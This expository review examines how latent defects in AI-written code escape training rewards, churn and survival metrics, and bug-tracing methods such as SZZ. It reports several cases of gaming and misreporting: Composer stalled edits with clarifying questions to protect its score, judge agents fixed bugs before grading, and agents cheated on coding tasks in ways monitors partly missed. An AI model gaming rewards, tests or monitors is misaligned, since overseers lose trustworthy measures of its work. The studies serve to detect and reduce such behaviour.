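In simulated training, waiting before scoring does not by itself expose later defects, because a defect surfaces only if somebody uses the program. The developer would also have to put every attempt to realistic use for weeks, including the many bad ones that an early model produces.

Training on real use avoids the need to simulate users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the Cursor editor trains its coding model, Composer, this way. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model, as often as every five hours. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. In the 10-day example, waiting only an hour for feedback would require a penalty of 72 points.

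They work this quickly partly because feedback becomes outdated. In an account of training its autocomplete model, Cursor explains that the standard calculation works only on actions sampled from the model being trained. With a new version every five hours, a defect found after 10 days would come from a model 48 versions old.

Old feedback can still improve a model. The Qwen Team labelled 535,737 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, then trained a model to move away from responses that the engineers had rejected. It solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on all the responses equally. But the labels came from what users wrote in the same conversation. After the opening request, 76.6% of their messages were neutral, often just the next request. An engineer who moves on like this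 may have a working feature or one with a defect that will surface later.

If the defect does surface, somebody has to decide which earlier action caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. When the shop undercharges business customers because of a discount rule that an agent copied a year earlier, the agent deserves some of the blame, but it is hard to say how many points to deduct. By then, dozens of other commits may have changed the surrounding code. *The Verification Horizon* lists credit assignment as an open problem even when agents build a whole project from scratch and are scored at the end.

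Some defects will also remain hidden past any cut-off. If defects take 100 days to surface on average, 74% are still hidden after a 30-day wait, and training would count all of them as good work. This could make matters worse by favouring defects that take longer to find, since a shortcut that fails on day 2 would lose points and one that fails on day 60 would keep them.

One of Composer's measures has a similar weakness. In a trial with users, Jackson and colleagues report a 2.28% improvement in how often the agent's edits persisted in the codebase, but a latent defect also persists until someone notices it. At one stage, the model also avoided bad scores by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The developers saw the fall in editing in a chart and changed the reward. A defect nobody has found is much harder to see this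 way.

### Held-out tests

The alternative to waiting is to look for signs of later defects before scoring the task, most simply with held-out tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the model up to three tests per problem and hides the rest. If the reward came from the hidden tests, the shop's stored answers would fail as soon as one of them checked the price of 120 clips. According to the paper, failing hidden tests doesn't prove reward hacking, but the reward doesn't require that proof, since an honest mistake that would overcharge customers should lose points too.

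Code can pass hidden tests and still be wrong elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified hides its grading tests from agents. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 agent-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether an agent or a person had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used that rate to adjust for how strict they were in general. Even after the adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. On the same adjusted basis, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

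The experts rejected some patches because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so not every rejection was for a defect. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The study is good evidence that hidden tests miss faults an expert can see by reading the code, but we can't tell from it how many faults the experts also missed.

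Hidden tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems uncommon in the sample that METR examined, where maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one of 27 issues. But a faulty test lowers *a*, the honest pass rate, and so gives a larger advantage to a shortcut that gets around the test. The Qwen Team therefore had an AI judge remove tasks whose tests didn't match the task descriptions. Training on the remaining tasks produced better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third.

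### Quality penalties

A developer can also deduct points for code that looks hard to maintain, and there is some evidence that this works. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), including an automated quality score in the reward led to code that expert annotators rated more highly.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that models often game a single automated quality score, in some cases by writing trivial code. Jackson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model learns to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity score. When Kadam compared techniques using equal amounts of computing, fine-tuning and repeated feedback from an analyser beat generating several programs and keeping the best, but only on the analysers' own warning counts.

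A quality penalty would do little to prevent the shop's stored answers. The special-cased and correct versions of `order_total` each have two branches, so their cyclomatic complexity is the same, and the special-cased version is one line shorter. The penalty is better suited to technical debt, where the problem is the code itself.

### Model judges

A model that judges the code can look for things no test or analyser covers, such as a requirement the agent dropped. But its rewards depend on what it can see. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, some judges saw only the source code and screenshots, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. A judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this, but it can catch only the defects that show up in the actions it tries. It would find the shop's missing check for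 repeated orders only if it uploaded the same file twice.

The team also tried using an agent to judge whole projects. At first it often read the code without running it, and it sometimes fixed a bug before grading the program or explained away a failed test. After the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this, its accuracy at picking the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, accuracy was 70.4%. The researchers counted a program as best if it passed the most tests from the original project, so a judge would have lost accuracy by correctly marking a program down for a defect those tests missed.

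Judging how an agent worked, instead of the code it produced, had a much larger effect. The Qwen researchers ran a monitor over the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward when the monitor found a known kind of cheating, such as opening the original pull request. They updated the monitor as the model found new ways to cheat. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with the help of a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

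This is strong evidence that catching shortcuts before scoring changes what a model learns, but weaker evidence about latent defects. The same monitor defined and counted the shortcuts, so the figures leave out any it didn't recognise. It also mainly targeted ways of finding the published fix, and a copied fix is usually correct code.

### Tasks in which agents inherit their own code

A developer can make some later problems appear sooner by having the agent continue from its own work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real Python projects, and SlopCodeBench does it with new programs. Each SWE-CI task starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them,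 and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

After each round, the benchmark calculates how much of the gap between the two versions the agent has closed. If the old version passes 40 tests and the later one passes 60, code that passes 50 scores 0.5. Code that passes fewer tests than the old version gets a negative score. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average of these scores:

```
EvoScore = sum of (γ^i × score in round i) / sum of γ^i
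```

With γ = 1, every round counts equally, and a larger γ gives more weight to later rounds. Suppose one agent starts well and then breaks things, scoring 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.59.

Agents often broke working code. Most of the 20 models made at least one passing test fail in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half. An end-of-task reward based only on the final round would miss any damage the agent had repaired by then.

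SWE-CI is a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues don't train a model on it. It would also have weaknesses as a reward. Its requirements come from a fixed set of tests, so a defect that none of them covers would not lower the agent's reward. A high γ would also let an agent neglect the early rounds and catch up at the end. Extra rounds expose a defect only if they trigger it, so the database export that loads a whole table into memory would go undetected through all 20 rounds unless one of them used a very large table.

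The compute required is another obstacle. The experiments used more than 10 billion tokens, roughly 5 million for each model on each task, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at every task.

Credit assignment is easier than in a real project because the same agent wrote all the changes, but a low score in round 12 could still come from a bad decision in round 3 or from a hard requirement. Pan and colleagues used a paired design for evaluation. A developer could base part of the reward on the difference between the two runs, which would cancel out the difficulty of the task but cost about twice as much.

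Such a reward would probably penalize agents mainly for breaking earlier tests, since those failures accounted for the agents' disadvantage in that study. Rerunning the old tests after each task would catch the same failures with fewer resources. The strongest reason to include later stages is that Patel and colleagues' agents usually did worse on agent-written code, even though that code had passed every existing test.

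### Instructions and other training

A trained agent will not necessarily take every shortcut its reward allows. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so if none of the eight attempts at the pricing function had stored the answers, the update would not have directly encouraged storing them. Developers also train models in other ways and give them instructions. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, telling agents that the specification took priority over the tests stopped the cheating completely.

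Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such training holds up. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, five rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation, then trained it further on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Without the rules, the same further training raised the model's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's contest problems from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

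The earlier training still had some effect on short written tasks unlike the coding ones, where the models with rules cheated less than the original model did after the same further training. The researchers chose coding tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the pressure to cheat was probably stronger than in a carefully checked training set. Larger models may also retain their rules better. Even so, the result is a reason to fix the reward as well as the instructions.

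Rules against cheating also do little about honest mistakes. An honest agent might write the pricing function, see it pass on the three test orders and stop, or it might go on to try an order of 120 clips. If the score depends only on the tests, the extra check can't raise it, and if the reward penalises long attempts, the check lowers the score.

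## What code churn and code survival can and cannot show

A training score doesn't reflect what happens to code after the agent submits it, but a project's Git history records every later edit. Researchers summarise those edits with two measures. Code churn is the share of new lines changed or deleted soon after they are written, often within two weeks. Code survival is how long a line stays unmodified after the merge. Both are easy to compute for thousands of projects, but neither measures whether the code was correct.

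Four pieces of the cable-clip shop's program illustrate the problem.

| Code | What happened to it | Churned? | Faulty when merged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column order for the spreadsheet upload | The owner asked for a different order on day 4 | Yes | No |
| Discount rule with 0.09 typed for 0.90 | A programmer corrected it on day 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Label on the order button | Nobody has touched it for a year | No | No |
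| Invoice page that doesn't check who opens it | Nobody has touched it for a year | No | Yes |

Only the invoice page still contains a latent defect, but a survival study would not distinguish it from the button label. An early change can likewise mean either that the code was bad or that the owner was still deciding what to build.

Survival can also miss a defect that somebody has found and fixed. If the upload doesn't check for repeated orders and the owner has that fixed, the fix may only add new lines, so every line the agent wrote survives.

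### GitClear's churn reports

The best-known churn figures come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. Harding and Kloster (*Coding on Copilot*, 2024) examined 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two-thirds came from private companies and the rest from open-source projects, according to DevClass. A line counted as churned if a developer pushed it to the repository and someone reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks. Developers often push code before anyone reviews it, so churn may include corrections made before the code was accepted, and the faults fixed at that stage were never latent defects.

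Churn was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. The report's abstract gives a projection that churn would double from its 2021 level in 2024. Harding and Kloster got this projection by having a GPT-4 assistant fit a curve to the yearly figures, and the curve reached 7.1% for 2024.

GitClear had no record of which lines an AI had written. To link churn to GitHub Copilot, it assumed that Copilot's prevalence was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and reported a correlation of 0.98 between that prevalence and churn. With so few yearly figures, almost anything that grew over the same period would correlate about as strongly. The slides presenting GitClear's metrics in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) also use yearly figures for AI adoption, taken from developer surveys.

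The 2024 report also found that 71.3% of the lines developers updated or deleted in 2023 were less than two weeks old, up from 64.7% in 2022. This is a share of changed lines, not of all new code, so it is easy to misread as churn. It can rise without any increase in churn if a project has more new code to revise, or if its developers have stopped revising old code.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and reported that short-term churn had increased again. It also found more duplicated code and less moved code. GitClear treats moved code as a sign of reuse. These were still trends across all code, whether people or AI wrote it.

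The next report, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), had better data on AI use. It used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to measure how much each developer used AI in a given week. The sample covered 2,172 developer-weeks in commercial teams from September to December 2025.

| | Non-users | Regular AI users | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines per week | 9 | 87 | 9.4 |
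| Output (average of several measures) | – | – | 4.2 |

Regular users therefore churned about 2.2 times as much code for the same output. But the records measure how much each developer used AI without identifying which lines it wrote, so the developer could have typed some of the churned lines by hand.

The two groups differed in more than their AI use. Harding notes that heavy users are more likely to be senior engineers, to work at start-ups and to be building prototypes, which people rewrite constantly. He found that regular users produced about 25% more than they had a year earlier, far less than the fourfold gap between the groups. The churn ratio also compares different people, and much of it may therefore have little to do with AI.

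In GitClear's 2024 report, Harding and Kloster said churn was best understood as changes that were incomplete or erroneous when the author pushed them. In its 2026 report, GitClear lists several causes, including indecision about the product, and says churn is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code". The later interpretation is better, and it makes the earlier report less alarming.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a July report by the developer-tools companies GitClear and GitKraken, covering 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication was up 81%, but Harding said churn had risen "only somewhat". "Legacy refactoring", meaning changes to code untouched for over 12 months, was down 74% since 2023. If developers revise old code less often, its lines will survive longer whatever their quality.

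GitClear benefits when managers worry about these trends. It recommends itself among the tools for detecting bad code in its 2024 report, and it offers to produce the same data for the reader's team in its January 2026 report. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and GitClear also reports in the January document that AI users write more tests. But outsiders can't check the private repositories behind much of the data, so the interpretation deserves more caution than the counts.

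### DORA's findings on stability

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software professionals about whole teams instead of tracking lines of code. Its measure of delivery stability reflects how often a release goes wrong and needs repair. Second-hand accounts of its 2024 result differ. LeadDev says that every 25% increase in AI use "creates" 7.2% more instability, while Harding's January report says that a 25% increase goes with roughly 15% more defects. The finding is a correlation in both accounts, so LeadDev's "creates" is too strong.

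Google Cloud (2025) reports that the 2025 edition still found a negative relationship between AI adoption and stability, and blames weak testing and slow feedback in teams that now produce more changes. Throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, had improved, but "often at the cost of stability", as Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025*. He told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised to see throughput improve first.

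*「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (@IT, 2026, in Japanese) covers findings that Google published in June 2026 from a DORA report on the financial return from AI-assisted development. It reports that many organisations are temporarily less productive and less stable after adopting AI. It attributes this to the time needed to learn the tools, the extra work of checking AI-written code, and testing and approval processes that can't keep up with the volume.

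Stability is a more direct measure of defects than churn because it tracks actual failures. But DORA's measure covers only failures that somebody noticed, usually soon after a release, so it would miss the shop's open invoice page. The surveys also can't separate faults in AI-written code from the effects of releasing more code overall.

### Following individual lines

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, avoided several of these problems by tracking 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. The pull requests came from AIDev, and an audit of a sample broadly supported its agent labels. Tracking ran from each line's merge until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of follow-up for each line. The researchers have since revised the paper, but some writers still cite the January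 2026 version, which reported different results.

One study tested whether agent code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon replace it. It found instead that agent lines changed at a rate about 17% lower than human lines in the same repository when each pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

The result depended on the agent. The ratio was 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) for what the researchers call supervised assistants, which work on tasks a developer starts and reviews. It was 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) for Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer, so Devin's code did not clearly differ from human code. Of the 1,055 pull requests from supervised assistants, 980 came from Copilot and OpenAI's Codex and only 31 from Claude Code, far too few to judge it separately.

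The gap between agent and human code appeared only later in the life of a line.

| Time since merge | HR, all agents | HR, supervised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1.01 (0.83–1.23) | 1.10 (0.84–1.44) |
| Days 14–90 | 0.85 (0.72–1.01) | 0.79 (0.64–0.99) |
| After day 90 | 0.65 (0.53–0.80) | 0.47 (0.36–0.61) |

In the first two weeks, the period GitClear's churn measure covers, people changed 9.6% of human-written lines, 8.3% of lines from supervised assistants and 12.0% of Devin's lines. By the end of the study, 34.5% of the human-written lines had changed, so a two-week window misses most of the changes, including many bug fixes.

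The late gap may have arisen because the agents' lines needed fewer changes, or because people avoided code they hadn't written. The kind of file also mattered, since lines in test files generally lasted longer and the supervised assistants wrote more test code. Test files and each file's history together accounted for about a quarter of the difference.

Timing is a more serious problem. The typical pull request from a supervised assistant was merged in June 2025, about ten weeks after the typical human one, so "after day 90" covers different months for the two groups. In a comparison limited to code merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). That estimate is imprecise because few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month. The study is good evidence that this agent code was not replaced unusually fast, but much weaker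 evidence that it lasts longer.

### How one project can look 91% or 1% modified

The 0.83 also depends on how the researchers counted. They explain why with an invented repository of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody changes those lines.

```
Each line counts once:
    10,000 changed lines / (10,000 + 99 × 10) lines = 91%

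Each pull request counts once:
    (1 × 100% + 99 × 0%) / 100 pull requests = 1%
```

Both calculations are correct. The 91% is the chance that a randomly chosen line has changed, while the 1% describes the code in an average pull request. Neither figure reflects defects, because only the formatting changed.

Devin's real figures show a similar pattern. Its largest pull request contains 41.6% of all its lines. When every pull request counts equally, people changed 38.0% of Devin's code and 34.5% of the human code. When every line counts equally, they changed 23.6% of Devin's code and 30.1% of the human code. Whether Devin's code looks more or less durable than human code therefore depends on the weighting.

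Rahman and colleagues preferred to count pull requests equally because they wanted to describe typical contributions. When they counted every line equally, the ratio for all agents was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), and no difference was statistically significant. In one analysis, which followed blocks of neighbouring lines without weighting them, Devin's code changed sooner, with a ratio of 1.24 (interval 1.00 to 1.53).

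Which files are counted can matter even more. Projects often store copies of other people's code or files generated by a program, and replacing such a file changes all its lines at once. Including these files raised the unweighted share of changed human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%. Most of those lines came from a single bundled file.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), varied nine such choices, including the weighting, the files kept, the length of the observation window and the definition of a change. It combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses of the same pull requests.

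Code from supervised assistants, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in almost every analysis, which is more often than chance would produce, though the size of the difference varied. It changed sooner only in analyses that tracked blocks of lines by their line numbers, a method that performed badly in a manual check.

The conclusion about Devin depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. If a maintainer runs a formatting tool that changes 5,000 of Devin's lines, an analysis that treats every line as independent counts this as 5,000 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last, although the maintainer made only one decision. Clustering the standard errors by repository accounts for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change together, and usually widens the confidence intervals.

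| How Devin's code was compared with human code | Analyses finding that it changed sooner |
|---|---|
| Across repositories, lines treated as independent | 15 of 22 |
| Across repositories, errors clustered by repository | 3 of 22 |

Three is no more than the researchers got after shuffling the labels at random, which removes any real difference between the groups. When they compared code only within the same repository, no analysis detected a difference. The 15 results should carry little weight, because lines in the same project aren't independent. But with only 215 repositories, the study could have missed a modest real difference.

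Even deciding whether a line has changed is difficult. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down, and a program that checks line 40 now checks different code. To test methods for tracking lines, one researcher read the histories of 299 lines by hand. When tracking by line number reported a change, it was right only about 36% of the time. A method that followed the line itself through moves and file renames was right about 99% of the time, though it missed about 7% of the lines that had changed.

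The follow-up also tried a stricter definition that counts only changes to a program's structure, such as a new condition, and excludes changes to names and values. This removes many trivial edits, but it would also exclude the correction of the shop's discount from 0.09 to 0.90. The stricter definition changed the size of the differences between agents and people but not their direction.

### Why other survival studies disagree

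The follow-up describes other studies that reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human code survives longer than code from all five agents they studied, though the effects were small. Kraishan found that no agent's code churned more than human code.

| Study | What it followed | For how long | Result for agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | All lines added by a pull request's first commit | Up to 3 weeks | Less likely to survive intact |
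| Kraishan | Later commits to a pull request's most-changed file | 90 days | Less churn than human code or about the same, depending on the agent |
| Xia and Miller | Each added line | Up to a year | No clear difference overall |
| Rahman and colleagues | Each added line | 5–12 months | Changed later or at about the same rate, depending on the agent and method |

Popescu and colleagues measured whether a commit kept all its added lines, which is less likely for a larger commit. If each line has an independent 1% chance of changing, a 5-line commit has a 95% chance of surviving intact and a 500-line commit has less than a 1% chance. A difference in commit size could therefore look like a difference in quality. Their three-week window also falls mostly within the period when Rahman and colleagues found no advantage for agent code.

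Kraishan measured churn as the number of follow-up commits divided by the number of lines the pull request changed. One later commit gives a 10-line pull request a score of 0.1 and a 1,000-line one a score of 0.001, so this measure may favour agents that submit large changes. It also counts commits that change the same file but not the agent's lines. On this measure, Claude Code had the lowest churn and Devin was level with people, although projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

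When Rahman and colleagues applied five published designs to their own data, a single change of method altered the result of each one. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about agent code lasting longer or shorter unless they know what the researchers counted. Method may not explain every disagreement, since the original studies also covered different projects and months.

### What churn says about latent defects

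Even a perfect measure of churn could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 lines, 30 of them faulty, and each team changes 200 sound lines in the first two weeks to add features. One team tests its code much more thoroughly after merging.

| | Thorough team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines fixed within two weeks | 25 | 5 |
| Lines changed for other reasons | 200 | 200 |
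| Churn | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| Faulty lines still hidden | 5 | 25 |

The careless team has five times as many hidden faults and slightly lower churn. If the two teams had tested equally well but one had written worse code, the worse code would have had higher churn. Someone who sees only the two percentages can't tell which situation applies.

Earlier research cited in the follow-up found that the amount of churn in a piece of software, relative to its size, predicts how many defects people find there. A heavily revised file is therefore a reasonable place to look for bugs, but people also find more bugs in the code they work on most.

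Rahman and colleagues' predictions of which agent-written files would change support the view that churn mainly reflects activity. A simple model using only a file's size and recent edits ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the best models using the words in the code.

Long survival is just as ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up similar shares of the changes to lines written by agents and by humans, so they see no sign that agents' defects surface later. But their bug-fix data omit any defect that nobody had found by the end of 2025.

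Code that hides failures, like the block Claude Code wrote for ArchiveBox, can survive especially long because maintainers may have no reason to edit it. The July GitClear report found 47% more code of this general kind in 2026 than in its base year, though some of it will be legitimate error handling. If the increase is real, the slower growth in churn that Harding found encouraging could be partly due to failures going unnoticed.

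## Tracing a later bug to an agent's commit

To show that an agent caused a bug, an investigator has to link the failure to the commit that fixed it, the fix to the commit that introduced the fault, and that commit to its author. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. Even a correct chain doesn't show whether the agent took a shortcut, so the investigator also needs the record of the agent's session.

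### From failure to fix

Suppose a customer of the cable-clip shop orders exactly 50 clips and pays $200 instead of $180, and a programmer then corrects the discount rule. If the programmer mentions the customer's complaint in the commit message, anyone can link it to the fix. But a researcher who finds only "Update pricing" a year later may not realise that the commit fixed anything.

Researchers who study thousands of commits often sort them by keywords in the commit messages. Rahman and colleagues, who sorted later changes to agents' code this way, warn that the method was only moderately accurate in earlier work. They also found that a search for "auth", meant to identify security work, also matches "Co-authored-by", the line that often credits an agent, which creates a false difference between agents' code and people's.

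### From fix to introducing commit

The standard method for this step is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It takes the lines that the fix deletes and uses version control (`git blame` in Git) to find the commit that last changed each one. An edited line counts as one line deleted and another added.

| Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmer | Writes `order_total` with the $4 unit price |
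| 2 | Agent | Adds the 10% discount, starting with `if quantity > 50:` |
| 3 | Programmer | Changes the label on the order button |
| 4 | Programmer | Adds a phone number to the contact page |
| 5 | Programmer | Fixes the discount rule |

Commit 5 makes this change:

```
- if quantity > 50:
+ if quantity >= 50:
```

Running `git blame` on the version just before the fix shows that commit 2 last changed the line the fix deletes, so SZZ correctly identifies the agent's commit. Risse and Böhme (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that SZZ assumes the lines a fix removes are the lines that introduced the bug. Small changes to the history can break that assumption.

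Suppose the agent had typed `if quantity>50:` and the programmer had run a formatting tool in commit 4 that added the spaces. Commit 4 would be the last to have changed the line, so SZZ would attribute the agent's bug to the programmer. It would also attribute a programmer's old mistake to an agent that had reformatted it. A variant called AG-SZZ ignores changes to spacing and comments, but it would still select commit 4 if that commit had renamed `qty` to `quantity`. Another variant, RA-SZZ, tries to detect changes that reorganise code without altering what it does.

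A fix can also include unrelated work. If commit 5 also corrected a spelling mistake in the button label, SZZ would name both commit 2 and commit 3. Some variants keep only one candidate. R-SZZ keeps the most recent, so here it would wrongly pick commit 3.

Two correct commits can cause a bug when merged. Suppose the shop stores its discount as 0.10, and an agent working on a separate branch writes the spreadsheet upload to multiply each total by `(1 - discount)`. Meanwhile, a programmer changes the stored value to 10, meaning 10%, and updates all the existing code to match. Each change passes its tests, but after both merges the upload prices 120 clips at 480 × (1 − 10), or minus $4,320. SZZ traces this same bug to the agent's commit if the programmer fixes the upload, but to the programmer's own commit if the programmer changes the stored value back.

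SZZ cannot trace an omission when the fix only adds lines. If the upload never checked for repeated orders, the programmer adds the check and deletes nothing, so there is no line to run `git blame` on. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that 17.47% of bug fixes in a large set from the Linux kernel delete no lines. In another 7.20%, the bug came from a change to a different file. For example, a programmer might rename a function and forget to update a call to it in another file, and the fix would change only the call. `git blame` therefore cannot find the bug-introducing commit for nearly a quarter of these fixes.

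### Testing the tracers on artificial histories

Real projects mix these complications together, so a tracer's overall score doesn't show which of them it can handle. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) contains 279 small artificial Git histories in 17 categories, each with a known answer. In most of them, a tracer passes only if it names every commit necessary for the bug and no others. In one history, two commits each write half of a faulty condition on the same line, and `git blame` finds only the second.

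They ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations. One tool, PyDriller, passed 161 histories, while a rule that always named the second commit passed 160. The two passed only 97 of the same histories, so PyDriller was doing more than its total suggests. No configuration passed any of the 17 histories about omissions and deletions. No tool named a commit in the 14 where the fix only added code.

Tracing individual words and symbols instead of whole lines solved some cases, including the condition written in two halves, but failed in new ones. One fix changed `return locked` to `return !locked`. This adds one symbol and deletes none, so the tool had nothing to trace.

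Artificial histories can't show how accurate a tool is on real projects or how often each problem occurs there. Higo and colleagues also didn't test tracers based on language models, which can read a fix and look elsewhere for the bug's cause.

### LLM-based tracers

Risse and Böhme compared such tracers with the older variants on real bugs. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of commits named by the tool that did introduce the bug) and recall (the share of bug-introducing commits that the tool finds).

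| Method | Linux (200 fixes) | GitHub, C and C++ (100) | GitHub, Java (75) | Apache (243) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ, 2005 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| R-SZZ | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| LLM4SZZ, 2025 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent, 2026 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On the Linux fixes, all six rule-based refinements tested did worse than the original 2005 SZZ algorithm. LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model to judge candidates in a fixed sequence of steps, did about 10 points better than the original on the same fixes.

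SZZ-Agent runs Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent first judges the commits that `git blame` returns. If there are none, or the agent rejects them all, SZZ-Agent runs a binary search through the history of every file the fix touched, checking at each midpoint whether the bug was already present. Once 33 or fewer commits remain, the agent chooses among them. A simpler version skips the binary search and lets the agent search all the candidates for short pieces of text from the fix. It scored 0.81 on the Linux set and cost 43% less to run.

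Memory doesn't explain SZZ-Agent's improvement, even though the model could have seen those Linux fixes during training. SZZ-Agent also scored 0.81 on kernel fixes published after the model's training data ended, compared with 0.56 for the original SZZ. The quality of the fix's commit message matters more. Without the message, SZZ-Agent scored 0.73 on the newer fixes, which may be closer to how it would perform on a project with messages like "Update pricing".

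Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave Claude Code even more freedom by handing it a whole repository and a fix and asking it to find the commit that introduced the bug. On 79 Java fixes, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 scored 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the simpler agent from Risse and Böhme and 0.392 for basic SZZ. Each run took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents. Claude Code usually read the list of past commits and then opened the promising ones, and only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

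In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the reference answer at least once. Kondo and colleagues examined all 22 and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six, the reference was wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single clear answer. In four of those nine, one commit introduced a latent bug and a later one triggered it by changing how the program used the code. A study of agents' bugs would have to decide which of the two commits to count, and that choice could affect its results.

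After correcting or removing the doubtful cases, the researchers were left with 67, on which Claude Code scored 0.938. This score is probably too high, because they re-examined only the cases where Claude Code had lost marks. A case where Claude Code's answer matched an error in the reference would still count as a success. The original score of 0.771 is too low, because it penalises Claude Code for some correct answers.

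Most of these datasets also consist of bugs whose introducing commit a developer had named in the fix. Developers can only name a commit they have found, so the bugs that are hardest to trace are probably missing. The researchers also didn't choose the bugs to represent agents' code, and a tracer's errors matter most when they affect agents and people differently. Suppose agents and people each introduce 100 bugs, but the fixes for 40 of the agents' bugs only add lines, compared with 15 of the people's. If SZZ traces all the rest, it finds 60 agent bugs and 85 human ones, so agents appear to introduce far fewer bugs than people when both introduced the same number.

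An LLM-based tracer would reduce this bias. Lyu and colleagues' tracer, AgentSZZ, improved recall over LLM4SZZ by up to 60% for fixes that delete no lines and by up to 300% for bugs that came from another file. These gains are relative, and the second looks large partly because LLM4SZZ found so few of those bugs.

### From commit to author

Git records an author for each commit, but an agent often works under its user's account, so researchers look for other signs. The AIDev collection relies on three:

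- the account that opened the pull request, such as Devin's own bot account
- the start of the branch name, such as `codex/` or `cursor/`
- a line in the description that names Claude as co-author.

These signs show that an agent took part in a pull request, but not who wrote each line. A developer may add commits to an agent's pull request, or rewrite most of it before the merge. To measure how often this happens, Rahman and colleagues inspected the commits in a random sample of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents.

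| Who made the substantial code changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| A person | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

A second person labelled 100 of them independently, and the two agreed closely. The agent label is a good sign that an agent did some of the work, which was true in 88.9% of cases, but it is a much weaker sign that the agent wrote a particular faulty line. If SZZ leads to a mixed pull request whose commits the project combined into one at the merge, it may be impossible to tell who wrote the line.

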